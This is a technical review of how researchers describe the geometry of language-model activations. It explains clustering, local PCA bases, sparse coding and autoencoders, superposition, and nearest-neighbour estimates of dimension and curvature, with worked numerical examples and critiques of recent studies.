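# Sparse Coding and Local Basis Estimation for Describing Activation Geometry in Large Language Models

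## Activations, clusters, local bases and sparse codes

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often study, an activation has 4,096 entries.

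Each activation is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each of the vector's entries, and the activations from a few million tokens form a cloud. Researchers who study activation geometry want to know how many directions the cloud spreads in, whether it has clumps or bends, and whether nearby points come from text with similar meanings. They hope to learn more about what the model represents from the cloud's shape than from the raw numbers, which are a poor guide because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

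The individual coordinates often have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about word embeddings and the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. One could apply any invertible linear map to such a vector and undo it in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates without changing what the model computes. Directions and distances are more promising to measure. However, most methods in this area rely on distance, and a map that stretches the cloud of activations changes the distances within it, although a rotation preserves them.

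These methods group nearby activations into clusters, fit a small set of directions (a local basis) to each cluster, and write each activation as a combination of a few directions (a sparse code). Some methods use only two of these steps, or merge them.

### Clusters and their main directions

The usual clustering algorithm is k-means. The user picks a number k and k starting centres. The algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no activation changes cluster. Each round either lowers the total squared distance between activations and their centres or leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm always stops. The final clusters depend on the starting centres and may not be the best partition.

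K-means returns k clusters whether or not the cloud of activations has gaps. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and k is 2, the centres settle at 0.25 and 0.75, and the border falls at 0.5, where nothing in the data changes. A cluster is therefore a convenient piece of the cloud, and showing that it is also a natural one requires further evidence.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its eigenvector. The first direction has the largest variance, and each later one has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to those before it. Applying PCA to one cluster and keeping the first r directions as the columns of a matrix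 U gives a local basis. An activation x in the cluster is then roughly μ + Uc, where μ is the cluster's centre and c contains only r numbers.

Different bases can span the same subspace, which is the set of all points one can reach by combining the basis directions. For example, two arrows at right angles on a tabletop span the plane of the table. If both turn by 45° within that plane, they still span it, although the tip of each arrow has moved by 0.77 of the arrow's length. More generally, if the columns of U are an orthonormal basis, U and UR span the same subspace for every rotation R and have the same projection matrix, UUᵀ. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) therefore rejects the difference between two basis matrices as a measure of the distance between subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) encounters the same ambiguity in the local bases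 it fits to language models, and it treats the subspace as the meaningful object, not any single direction within it. Naming one direction inside a local subspace, such as "the past-tense direction", requires evidence beyond the fit.

### Sparse codes

PCA gives each activation a coefficient on every direction that it keeps. In sparse coding there is a larger stock of directions, and each activation uses only a few. The stock is the dictionary E, whose columns are atoms of length one. The sparse code of an activation x is the vector z that minimises

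½‖x − Ez‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖x − Ez‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that sum.

The effect is easiest to see with an orthonormal dictionary, whose atoms are at right angles to each other. The problem then splits into minimising ½(β − z)² + λ|z| separately for each atom, where β is the projection of x onto that atom. Suppose two atoms have projections 2 and 0.3, and λ = 0.5.

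- For β = 2, setting the derivative z − 2 + 0.5 to zero gives z = 1.5. The total cost there is 0.875, against 1.0 at z = 2.
- For β = 0.3, moving z up from zero reduces the error term at a rate of 0.3 at most and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.5. The best choice is z = 0.

So the coefficients 2 and 0.3 become 1.5 and 0. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives the general rule, called soft thresholding, which moves every coefficient toward zero by λ and sets to zero any that would cross it. The zeros depend on the absolute value in the penalty. With a squared penalty, ½λz², the answer would be β/(1 + λ), or 1.33 and 0.2, and no nonzero coefficient would ever become zero. As a side effect, the absolute-value penalty also shrinks the coefficients that stay nonzero, here from 2 to 1.5. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) notes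 that researchers later found the same shrinkage in language-model dictionaries and called it feature suppression.

When atoms overlap, the closed-form formula no longer applies, and the code has to be computed with an iterative solver. Raising λ usually gives more zeros, but *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* shows a case in which it gives fewer. Finding the best code with at most k nonzero entries is NP-hard for general dictionaries, so the objective uses the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries.

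Usually the dictionary is unknown too. The standard procedure alternates between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed, while keeping each atom at length one. Without that constraint, lengthening the atoms and shrinking their coefficients would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe k-means as sparse coding in which each code has a single nonzero entry and the atoms are the cluster centres.

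### Linear features and superposition

Why should a handful of atoms be enough? The common answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as

activation ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ wⱼ

where ρⱼ is the strength of some property of the input, such as "is written in French", and wⱼ is a direction that belongs to that property. The direction is the same wherever in the cloud the activation lies. If an input has few of the many possible properties, the sum has few terms, and the activation has a sparse code.

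Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A layer of a network is mostly a linear map, so the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. Older evidence includes word-embedding arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". People mean different things by the hypothesis, however. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

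An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

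Superposition depends on sparsity because features interfere with one another, so reading off one also picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features that are never negative, whose directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another. The inner product of any two directions is −½. If only the feature along w₁ is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero with a ReLU recovers the features exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, which no decoder can distinguish from an input with no active features.

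Superposition requires feature directions that are not orthogonal to each other. Rotating two orthogonal feature directions by 45° relative to the neuron axes makes every neuron respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions remain orthogonal. Shi and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of superposition, which also requires that some decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy.

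The minimum interference between atoms depends on how many there are and on the dimension of their space. The Welch bound states that among N unit atoms in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((N − m)/(m(N − 1))). This bound is only 0.015 for 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, but it is 0.23 for 20 atoms in a local subspace of 10 dimensions. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than its space has dimensions, so the small dictionary is overcomplete in its local subspace even though 20 is far below 4,096. Arguments that interference is small in a whole layer therefore do not carry over to a local subspace.

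### Sparse autoencoders

Solving a minimisation problem for each of several billion activations is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns an encoder that computes the code in one pass, z = ReLU(Wx + b), and a decoder that rebuilds the activation as a sum of atoms weighted by z, plus a constant. Training adjusts both jointly to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the code, much as in sparse coding. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

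*Towards Monosemanticity* uses an SAE instead of classical dictionary learning partly because an SAE is faster. Another reason is that an iterative solver might be too powerful, recovering features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should have about the same power.

With orthonormal atoms and no negative coefficients, the shortcut loses no accuracy. If W is Eᵀ and every entry of b is −0.5, the projections 2 and 0.3 from the earlier example become 1.5 and 0, as before. The shortcut can fail when atoms overlap. With the earlier three directions at 120° and at most two features active at once, every activation has exactly one valid code. An encoder unit for feature 1 computes ReLU(a·x + b) for some vector a and number b, and it should output 1 on w₁, w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃. Because the three directions sum to zero,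 w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + w₃ add up to w₁. Any weights that meet the three conditions therefore have b = 1, so the unit also outputs 1 on the zero activation, where feature 1 is absent.

O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that when there are more possible features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, an encoder of this form cannot recover every sparse code, even where an ideal solver could. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. In their experiments on GPT-2 activations, encoders with extra layers gave features that were easier to interpret. Another option is to keep the SAE's dictionary and solve for each activation's code directly, which takes more computation per input. An odd-looking SAE code can therefore come from the encoder even when the atoms are fine.

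### Why work locally

The linear picture so far uses one set of directions for the whole layer. If the cloud of activations bends, that set may need many more directions than any small region does. On a full circle, PCA finds two directions with half the variance each, but on an arc of 0.4 radians (about 23°), one direction accounts for 99.7% of the variance. The difference between the whole curve and a short piece grows with the number of dimensions the curve winds through. For example, the curve with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 10t and sin 10t has equal variance in all 20 directions over its full length, so PCA can discard none of them, yet any short enough piece is nearly straight. Branching has a similar effect. Fifty flat sheets, each extending in its own two directions, can together fill 100 dimensions, while a cluster inside one sheet needs only two.

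There is good evidence that language models contain curves of this kind. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fed Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied mainly in one quantity and ran PCA on the activations. Days of the week formed a ring, and colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it in a circle. When the researchers moved an activation smoothly from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the arrangement. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds rings for weekdays and months in the same model, and matching rings in its output probabilities. In the numerical tasks of *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), purely linear descriptions of concepts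 were often inadequate.

All of these studies start from concepts that vary continuously, or nearly continuously, in the world. They show that curved structures exist but provide much less evidence about how much of the activation cloud is curved. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) summarises several findings of low-dimensional, locally linear and clustered structure, but cautions that the cloud as a whole may not be a manifold in the strict mathematical sense (a smooth surface of fixed dimension).

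A ring also doesn't refute the linear representation hypothesis outright, because it lies in a plane and two global directions can reconstruct it perfectly. It does count against the idea that each concept has its own direction, since "Wednesday" is a position on the ring. Bhalla and colleagues propose a model that covers both cases. In it, an activation is a sum of points, each drawn from one of many low-dimensional surfaces, and only a few surfaces contribute at a time. If every surface is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. If the subspaces that contain the surfaces have more dimensions in total than the layer, the model describes superposition. In their tests, SAEs tended to spread a single curved surface over many atoms, which is one sign that a single dictionary can fit a layer poorly.

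That model also weakens the case for clusters. If an activation is the sum of a point on the weekday ring and a point on some unrelated surface, its neighbours have to be close to it on both. A cluster then describes a combination of concepts, and its local basis mixes directions from the ring and the surface.

### How far to trust a fitted basis

Each local fit also uses less data. Dividing a million activations among 5,000 clusters leaves an average of 200 per cluster, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The sample covariance matrix of 200 points has at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues, so PCA estimates zero variance in at least 3,897 directions, whatever the true variance is. For a broad class of distributions, *How close is the sample covariance matrix to the actual covariance matrix?* (2010) proves that a sample size roughly proportional to the dimension is enough for an accurate estimate. If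 the data spread evenly in all directions, a much smaller sample is not enough.

Covariance is easier to estimate when the data lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Puchkin, Noskov and Spokoiny (2023) recall in *Sharper dimension-free bounds on the Frobenius distance* that the accuracy of the estimate then depends on the effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. Eigenvalues of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.10 have an effective rank of 2.08. But small variances add up, and if each of the other 4,093 directions has a variance of 0.01, the effective rank rises to 43. Using the effective rank to judge accuracy is also somewhat circular, because researchers usually have to estimate it from the same few points.

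Three further ideas help in judging a local fit.

**The condition number** of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, and it measures how much a calculation with that matrix can magnify errors. An orthonormal basis has the ideal value of 1. Two unit atoms with an inner product of 0.99 have singular values of 1.41 and 0.1, and a condition number of 14. If an activation is fitted to these two atoms by least squares, an error of 0.01 in the activation can shift the coefficients by 0.1, while the reconstruction hardly changes. In an overcomplete dictionary the full set of atoms is linearly dependent, so the useful figure is the condition number of the atoms that are active together.

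**Principal angles** measure how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other, whichever bases describe them. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the angles. For example, a floor and a ramp that rises from it at 30° share one horizontal line, so their principal angles are 0° and 30°.

**The eigenvalue gap** determines which parts of a PCA result are stable. Suppose the true variances of a cluster along three orthogonal directions a, b and c are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.10. Within the plane of a and b, the covariance matrix has 1.00 and 0.98 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now let sampling error lower the variance along a by 0.01, raise the variance along b by 0.01, and add a covariance of 0.01 between them. The matrix becomes

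| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| **b** | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Its eigenvalues are still 1.00 and 0.98, but its two leading eigenvectors have turned by 45° and now point halfway between a and b. The plane they span has not moved. (The example adapts one in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*.) An error no larger than 0.02, the gap between the two eigenvalues, can turn the pair by any angle within that plane. The error in the table has a size of 0.014, measured as the most it can stretch a unit vector. An error of the same size that links b with c instead would tilt the plane by only 0.9°.

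The Davis–Kahan theorem generalizes this result with a bound on the rotation that grows with the error and shrinks as the gap between eigenvalues widens. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) proves that the sine of the angle between a true direction and its estimate is at most twice the error divided by the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. For direction a, that distance is 0.02 and the bound is 1.4, which rules out no angle because a sine cannot exceed 1. For the plane, the relevant gap is 0.88, the difference between 0.98 and 0.10. With the paper's extra factor of √2 for a two-dimensional subspace, the bound is 0.045, or a tilt of at most 2.6°.

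The estimated directions are less reliable for a cluster of 200 activations than in this example. If the points follow a normal distribution, the typical error in the covariance between a and b is about 0.07, several times the gap, so the two leading directions are close to arbitrary. The plane typically tilts towards c by about 1.4°. Reducing the error between a and b to 0.01 would take nearly 10,000 points. The eigenvalues are more stable than the directions because none can change by more than the size of the error. An estimate of how much a cluster varies may therefore be reliable even if the names given to its axes are not.

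The choice of r, the number of directions to keep, matters for the same reason. Keeping two directions here gives a stable subspace, but keeping one puts the cut between 1.00 and 0.98, which makes the subspace as unstable as the direction. An analysis that uses the same r for thousands of clusters will make some of its cuts at near-ties like this one, and noise alone can then produce large principal angles between two such clusters.

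## Measuring dimension and curvature from nearest neighbours

A local fit does not need a clustering algorithm. The simplest kind gives every activation its own neighbourhood, in five steps:

1. Choose an activation and find the k activations nearest to it.
2. Subtract the neighbours' mean from each of them.
3. Run PCA on the result.
4. Read off a dimension r, such as the number of directions that together cover 95% of the variance.
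5. Read off a curvature, such as the share of the variance that lies outside those r directions.

Step 5 relies on a smooth surface looking flat up close. The r directions span this flat piece (the tangent plane), and bending moves points off it, which adds to the leftover variance. However, the example rules in steps 4 and 5 do not work together. If r is the number of directions that cover 95% of the variance, the leftover share is at most 5% for every shape, so the dimension r has to be chosen another way.

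### Dimension from two distances

A common choice is TwoNN (for "two nearest neighbours"), an estimator that ignores directions. For each activation i it takes the distance s₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance s₂ to the second-nearest, and forms the ratio qᵢ = s₂/s₁. The estimated dimension of n activations is

d = n / Σᵢ log qᵢ

To see why, suppose that points spread evenly through a d-dimensional region, where the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d. Given the distance to the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius, so it lies within half that distance with probability (½)ᵈ. More generally, the ratio q exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so the average of log q is 1/d, which the formula inverts to get d.

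The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions, where the second neighbour is typically just 3.5% farther away than the first. Small changes in the distances can therefore have a large effect on the dimension estimate. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If the ratios are independent, the estimate's typical relative error is 1/√n, or about 2% for 1,800 activations.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied TwoNN to two sizes each of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For each layer, Mabrok sampled about 1,800 activations, one for every token in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. In all six models, the estimated dimension rose towards the middle layers and fell again towards the end. The peaks were between 19.2 and 22.1, although the activations have between 768 and 2,048 entries. A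 second estimator, which uses more than two neighbours, gave peaks of 23.1 to 29.8. Mabrok concludes that activations use only 1–3% of the available dimensions.

The agreement between models is striking, but 1,800 points are very few for a 20-dimensional space. If they filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, a point at the centre would have its nearest neighbour at roughly 69% of the ball's radius and its 25th nearest at 81%. TwoNN assumes constant density out to the second neighbour, and here that distance spans much of the cloud. Real activations clump, so many have closer neighbours than this, but the estimate then partly describes the clumps, which might just be repeated occurrences of the same word. The samples were also about the same size for all six models, which could explain some of the agreement.

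### How stable the estimate is

*Less is More* (2025) measures how much such choices affect the result. It uses a local version of TwoNN, which applies the formula to the L nearest neighbours of each activation in the sample and averages the results. For most tasks, the researchers sampled 7,000 text sequences, drew 60,000 activations from them and set L to 128. They removed duplicates because an activation with an exact copy has a neighbour at distance zero, which makes its ratio unusable. Their stability tests used the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. The median estimate was near 7, and half of the estimates fell between about 5.5 and 8.

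| What the researchers varied | Range | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Text sequences in the sample | 2,000 to 16,000 | The mean settles as the sample grows, and is similar for training, validation and test text |
| Activations in the sample | 10,000 to 100,000 | The mean settles quickly and differs little between random samples |
| Neighbourhood size L | Several values | Smaller neighbourhoods give a wider spread across activations |
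| Random noise added to every coordinate | Standard deviation 0.001 to 0.01 | The mean rises, by more than one dimension at 0.01 |

Noise raises the TwoNN estimate because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance, which makes the distances to neighbours more equal, as they would be in a space of higher dimension. For example, noise of 0.01 in each of 768 coordinates adds about 0.15 to the squared distance between any two activations. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 1 and the second at 1.154, the TwoNN estimate is 7 without noise. With noise, the ratio of the two distances falls to 1.134 and the estimate rises to 7.9.

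The wider spread at small L could come from sampling error, which for 128 ratios is about 9% even if the true dimension is the same everywhere. It could also arise because different regions of the cloud have different dimensions, which is the explanation *Less is More* favours. That would be a problem for the idea of a single surface. Mabrok proposes a test along these lines, in which a substantial change in estimated dimension with the radius of the neighbourhood would show that the activations do not lie on one well-defined manifold. The experiments on the six models do not include that test. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) runs a similar one, looking for changes in dimension with radius that a manifold of limited curvature would not allow, and finds that the embeddings fail. This result applies to the vectors that enter the first layer, whereas Mabrok's claim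 is about the layers after it.

*Less is More* treats its dimension estimates as relative, because their absolute size depends on the sample and on L. Relative changes are still informative. Training RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues lowered the local dimension of similar dialogues by 1.19 standard deviations, but changed it by only about 0.1 on Reddit comments and Wikipedia. In a model trained to recognise emotions, the mean fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit. This rise is smaller than the shift caused by noise of 0.01, so the comparison depends on the noise staying the same throughout training. Comparisons between papers are much harder. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), for example, uses 100 neighbours for each word, all from the same story.

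### Two incompatible curvatures

To measure curvature, Mabrok ran PCA on the k nearest neighbours of each activation and computed the share of variance outside the main directions, as in step 5. This share was on the order of 10⁻⁵ in every layer. Mabrok concludes that the cloud of activations is locally flat, meaning that its tangent plane approximates it well, as a smooth manifold requires.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, also ran PCA on nearest neighbours, using Qwen3-14B, a model with 5,120-dimensional activations. Their definition of curvature is

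κ = 1 − σ₁² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the neighbourhood and the sum runs over all of them. Squared singular values are proportional to the variances along the PCA directions (if the neighbourhood is centred), so κ is the share of variance outside the first direction alone. It measures departure from a straight line. A flat two-dimensional patch with equal variance in both directions has κ = 0.5, and a flat patch with equal variance in d directions has κ = 1 − 1/d.

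The table compares κ with the leftover share for some simple shapes, taking r to be each shape's true dimension.

| Shape | Share outside r directions | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | 0 | 0 |
| Arc of 0.4 radians | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Full circle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flat disc | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cap of a sphere, reaching out 0.2 of its radius | 0.002 | 0.501 |
| Flat 20-dimensional ball | 0 | 0.95 |

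The two measures agree only for curves. κ is nearly the same for a cap of a sphere and a flat disc, and it is highest of all for the flat 20-dimensional ball. A κ close to 1 in Qwen3-14B and a leftover share of 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 could therefore come from clouds of the same shape. Sahoo and colleagues also do not specify whether they subtract the neighbours' mean before computing σ₁. Without that step, the first direction mostly points from the origin to the neighbourhood, and a tight neighbourhood far from the origin has κ near zero whatever its shape.

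Sahoo and colleagues are themselves sceptical of such geometry, so none of this undermines their main argument. They gave the model 250 problems each from a deductive, an inductive and an abductive reasoning benchmark. A linear classifier separated the three types perfectly using the activations at layer 32, and TwoNN estimated their dimensions as 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6. After the researchers removed the part of the activations that they could predict linearly from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, the classifier did no better than chance. This control is severe because each type came from a single dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that it may also remove genuine signal. Still, the result leaves no reason to attribute the differences in dimension to reasoning. The difference between 28.5 and 33.6 could also be due to chance, because the researchers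 kept only the problems that the model answered correctly (about 183, 234 and 228), which makes the typical sampling errors about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2 dimensions.

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) defines curvature as the angle by which the path through activation space turns from one token to the next, and *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* defines it similarly. This differs from the curvature of the cloud of activations, because putting the same activations in a different order would change the path but not the cloud.

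### How large a neighbourhood

Real activations never lie exactly on a surface, so the leftover variance comes partly from bending and partly from noise. The balance depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Over a distance ε, a curve with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent by about ε²/2R, so bending becomes negligible in small neighbourhoods much faster than the neighbourhood itself shrinks. Noise stays the same size. Take points along a circle of radius 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 at right angles to it, and keep one direction:

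| Half-length of the arc | Leftover share from noise | Leftover share from bending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.26 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The tangent is most reliable at an intermediate arc, near 0.26. Measuring the bending requires a larger neighbourhood. The leftover share alone does not distinguish noise from bending, since it is just under 2% both for an arc of 0.13, where it is almost all noise, and for an arc of 0.50, where it is almost all bending. This circle also lies in a plane, so there is only one direction perpendicular to the tangent in which noise can add variance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 such directions, and the same noise in each would add up to a variance of 0.41, far more than the variance along any arc in the table.

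*Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data* (Zhang, Mezrag and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for surfaces in three dimensions that chooses the radius separately for each point. The method computes the share of variance in the first two directions for radii up to a fifth of the greatest distance between any two points. For the tangent plane, it uses the largest radius at which that share stays above a threshold. For curvature, it uses the radius at which the share is lowest, because bending should be most visible there. It then inverts the bending formula, so a neighbour at distance ε and height h above the tangent plane implies a curvature of 2h/ε². The average of the highest fifth of these values estimates one principal curvature, the average of the lowest fifth estimates the other, and their product estimates the Gaussian curvature.

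With 5,000 points and no noise, the correlation between estimated and true Gaussian curvature was 0.996 on a torus and 0.988 on an ellipsoid. The correlations fell to 0.865 and 0.325 with noise of 0.1, and to 0.408 and −0.018 with noise of 0.5. This may be partly because the rule for curvature picks a radius at which noise dominates. With noisy data, as in the circle example, the share of variance in the tangent directions can be lowest in the smallest neighbourhoods. Even so, in nearly every test the errors were much smaller than those of an earlier method with hand-set parameters.

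Applying the idea to language models would mean choosing both r and the radius, and each choice affects the other. It would also take far more data, because with 1,800 activations in 20 dimensions, even the smallest neighbourhoods may extend across much of the cloud, which leaves few radii to choose from.

### Noise makes flat surfaces look curved

One can also measure curvature by fitting a tangent plane at each of two nearby points and dividing the angle between the planes by the distance between the points. Mabrok uses a measure of this kind alongside the leftover share.

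Its weakness is that errors in the fitted planes do not average out, because an angle is never negative. Suppose the surface is a flat sheet with one normal direction, and noise tilts each fitted plane by 5° in a random direction. Two random tilts in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the planes end up about 7° apart. If the points are 0.5 apart, the calculation gives a curvature of about 0.25, the value for a sphere of radius 4. Using more neighbouring points makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to the true value of zero.

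*Curvature of High-Dimensional Data* (Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore, 2025) studied this bias on spheres of 3, 5, 10 and 12 dimensions, where the true curvature is one divided by the radius. The bias grew with both dimension and noise, and in high dimensions the estimates were too inaccurate to be useful. The bias was present even when the points lay exactly on the sphere, because a finite sample already tilts the fitted planes. Using more points did not solve the problem, even though the samples ranged from about 1,000 points for the 3-dimensional sphere of radius 1 to 145 million for the 12-dimensional sphere of radius 2.

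They also propose a correction, in which they simulate how far fitted planes tilt at a given noise level and point density, derive the distribution of measured angles that each true angle would produce, and pick the true angle that best explains the measurements. The corrected estimates clustered close to the right value. The correction requires the surface's dimension to be known, and so far it works only for surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space around them. It therefore doesn't yet apply to a 20-dimensional surface in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, where tangent planes can tilt into 748 directions.

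Since the bias is upwards, a small angle between fitted planes would be good evidence of flatness. Mabrok reports only that this measure stays bounded across layers. Any finite set of finite measurements is bounded, so this doesn't show that the angles are small.

### What a residual of 10⁻⁵ shows

After centring, k neighbours span at most k − 1 directions, so PCA with r components reproduces the neighbourhood exactly whenever r is at least k − 1. The leftover share is then zero for any data, apart from rounding error. Mabrok gives neither k nor r, so a reader cannot rule this out. If r were 20, roughly the estimated dimension, any neighbourhood of 21 or fewer points would look perfectly flat.

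The problem also arises when r is somewhat smaller. In a null control where the 25 neighbours are pure noise, equally strong in all 2,048 dimensions, keeping 20 directions gives a leftover share of only about 14%, although the data have no flat structure. When the same 20 directions are tested on new points from the same noise, the leftover share is 99%, so testing on neighbours not used in the fit is a simple safeguard. Noise alone would not give 10⁻⁵ at these settings. If k was several times r, Mabrok's value needs some other explanation.

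Sahoo and colleagues report using k = 25 neighbours, so a centred neighbourhood spans at most 24 directions. Where the estimated dimension is higher than 24, as it is for two of their three estimates, the neighbourhood cannot span the tangent space or reveal bending away from it. The first of 24 principal directions always has at least 1/24 of the variance, so κ cannot exceed 0.958 with centring, however many dimensions the cloud has.

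True flatness is one explanation for 10⁻⁵, but a curved surface can give the same number. For a neighbourhood of radius ε on a d-dimensional sphere of radius R, the leftover share is about

(ε/R)² / ((d + 2)(d + 4))

In 20 dimensions the denominator is 528. A strongly curved neighbourhood, extending half the sphere's radius, leaves a share of only 0.0005. The share is this small because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its rim. Bending therefore moves nearly all the points off the plane by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes that shift. On such a sphere, a leftover share of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a neighbourhood that extends 7% of the radius. Converting the leftover share into a curvature requires knowing ε.

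The unexplained share of the variance can also be tiny because the total variance is huge. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) finds that one or two directions carry most of the variance in GPT-2's final layer. It measures dimension with the participation ratio, which equals n when n directions share the variance equally. For the final layer of the smallest GPT-2, this ratio is 1.4, while Mabrok's neighbour-based estimate is 11.2. The low-variance directions still affect the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 leading PCA directions raised GPT-2's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) from 29.3 to 269. These figures describe a whole layer, and the variance within small neighbourhoods may be more evenly spread. But if a few directions dominate there too, the cloud could bend sharply in directions that affect predictions and still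 leave only 10⁻⁵ of the variance unexplained.

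## Coding an activation as a sparse mix of stored points

PCA describes a neighbourhood by its main directions. One can also write an activation as a weighted sum of a few stored points near it. In *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009) worked out when such a code is accurate. They wanted to learn a nonlinear function f on a curved surface from few labelled examples. In a language model, f could be the probability of some next token as a function of the activation.

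### Why near anchors matter

Local coordinate coding stores a set of anchor points v and gives each anchor a weight γᵥ for the point x, with weights that add up to 1. The reconstruction is x̂ = Σ γᵥv, and the same weights give an estimate of f(x), namely Σ γᵥf(v). For a smooth f, the error of that estimate has the bound

|f(x) − Σ γᵥf(v)| ≤ α‖x − x̂‖ + β Σ |γᵥ| ‖v − x̂‖²

where α limits how steep f is and β limits how far f departs from a straight-line approximation. The first term covers the reconstruction error, since f can change by at most α‖x − x̂‖ between x and x̂. The second comes from replacing f(x̂) by values at the anchors. To first order f is linear around x̂, and the linear parts cancel because the weighted offsets v − x̂ add up to zero. Only the bending of f remains, and it grows with the square of the distance to each anchor.

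The number of anchors does not appear in the bound. Ten anchors at distance 0.1 from x̂, with equal positive weights, contribute 0.01β to the second term, while two anchors at distance 1 contribute β.

The table codes the point x = (1, 0), on a circle of radius 1, from anchors at different angles. The function f is the square of the first coordinate, so f(x) = 1. Inside the circle, α = 2 and β = 1.

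| Anchors | Weights | Reconstruction error | Distance term | Bound | Actual error in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and −10° | ½, ½ | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.030 |
| 60° and −60° | ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 60°, −60° and 180° | ⅔, ⅔, −⅓ | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 |

The two near anchors are better on every measure than the two distant ones. Adding a third distant anchor makes the reconstruction exact but worsens the estimate of f, which falls to 0 when the true value is 1. A code can therefore have low reconstruction error and still estimate a curved function badly. For a linear function, β is zero, and any exact code gives the right answer however distant its anchors are. A matrix multiplication in the next layer is linear, so near anchors have no advantage there.

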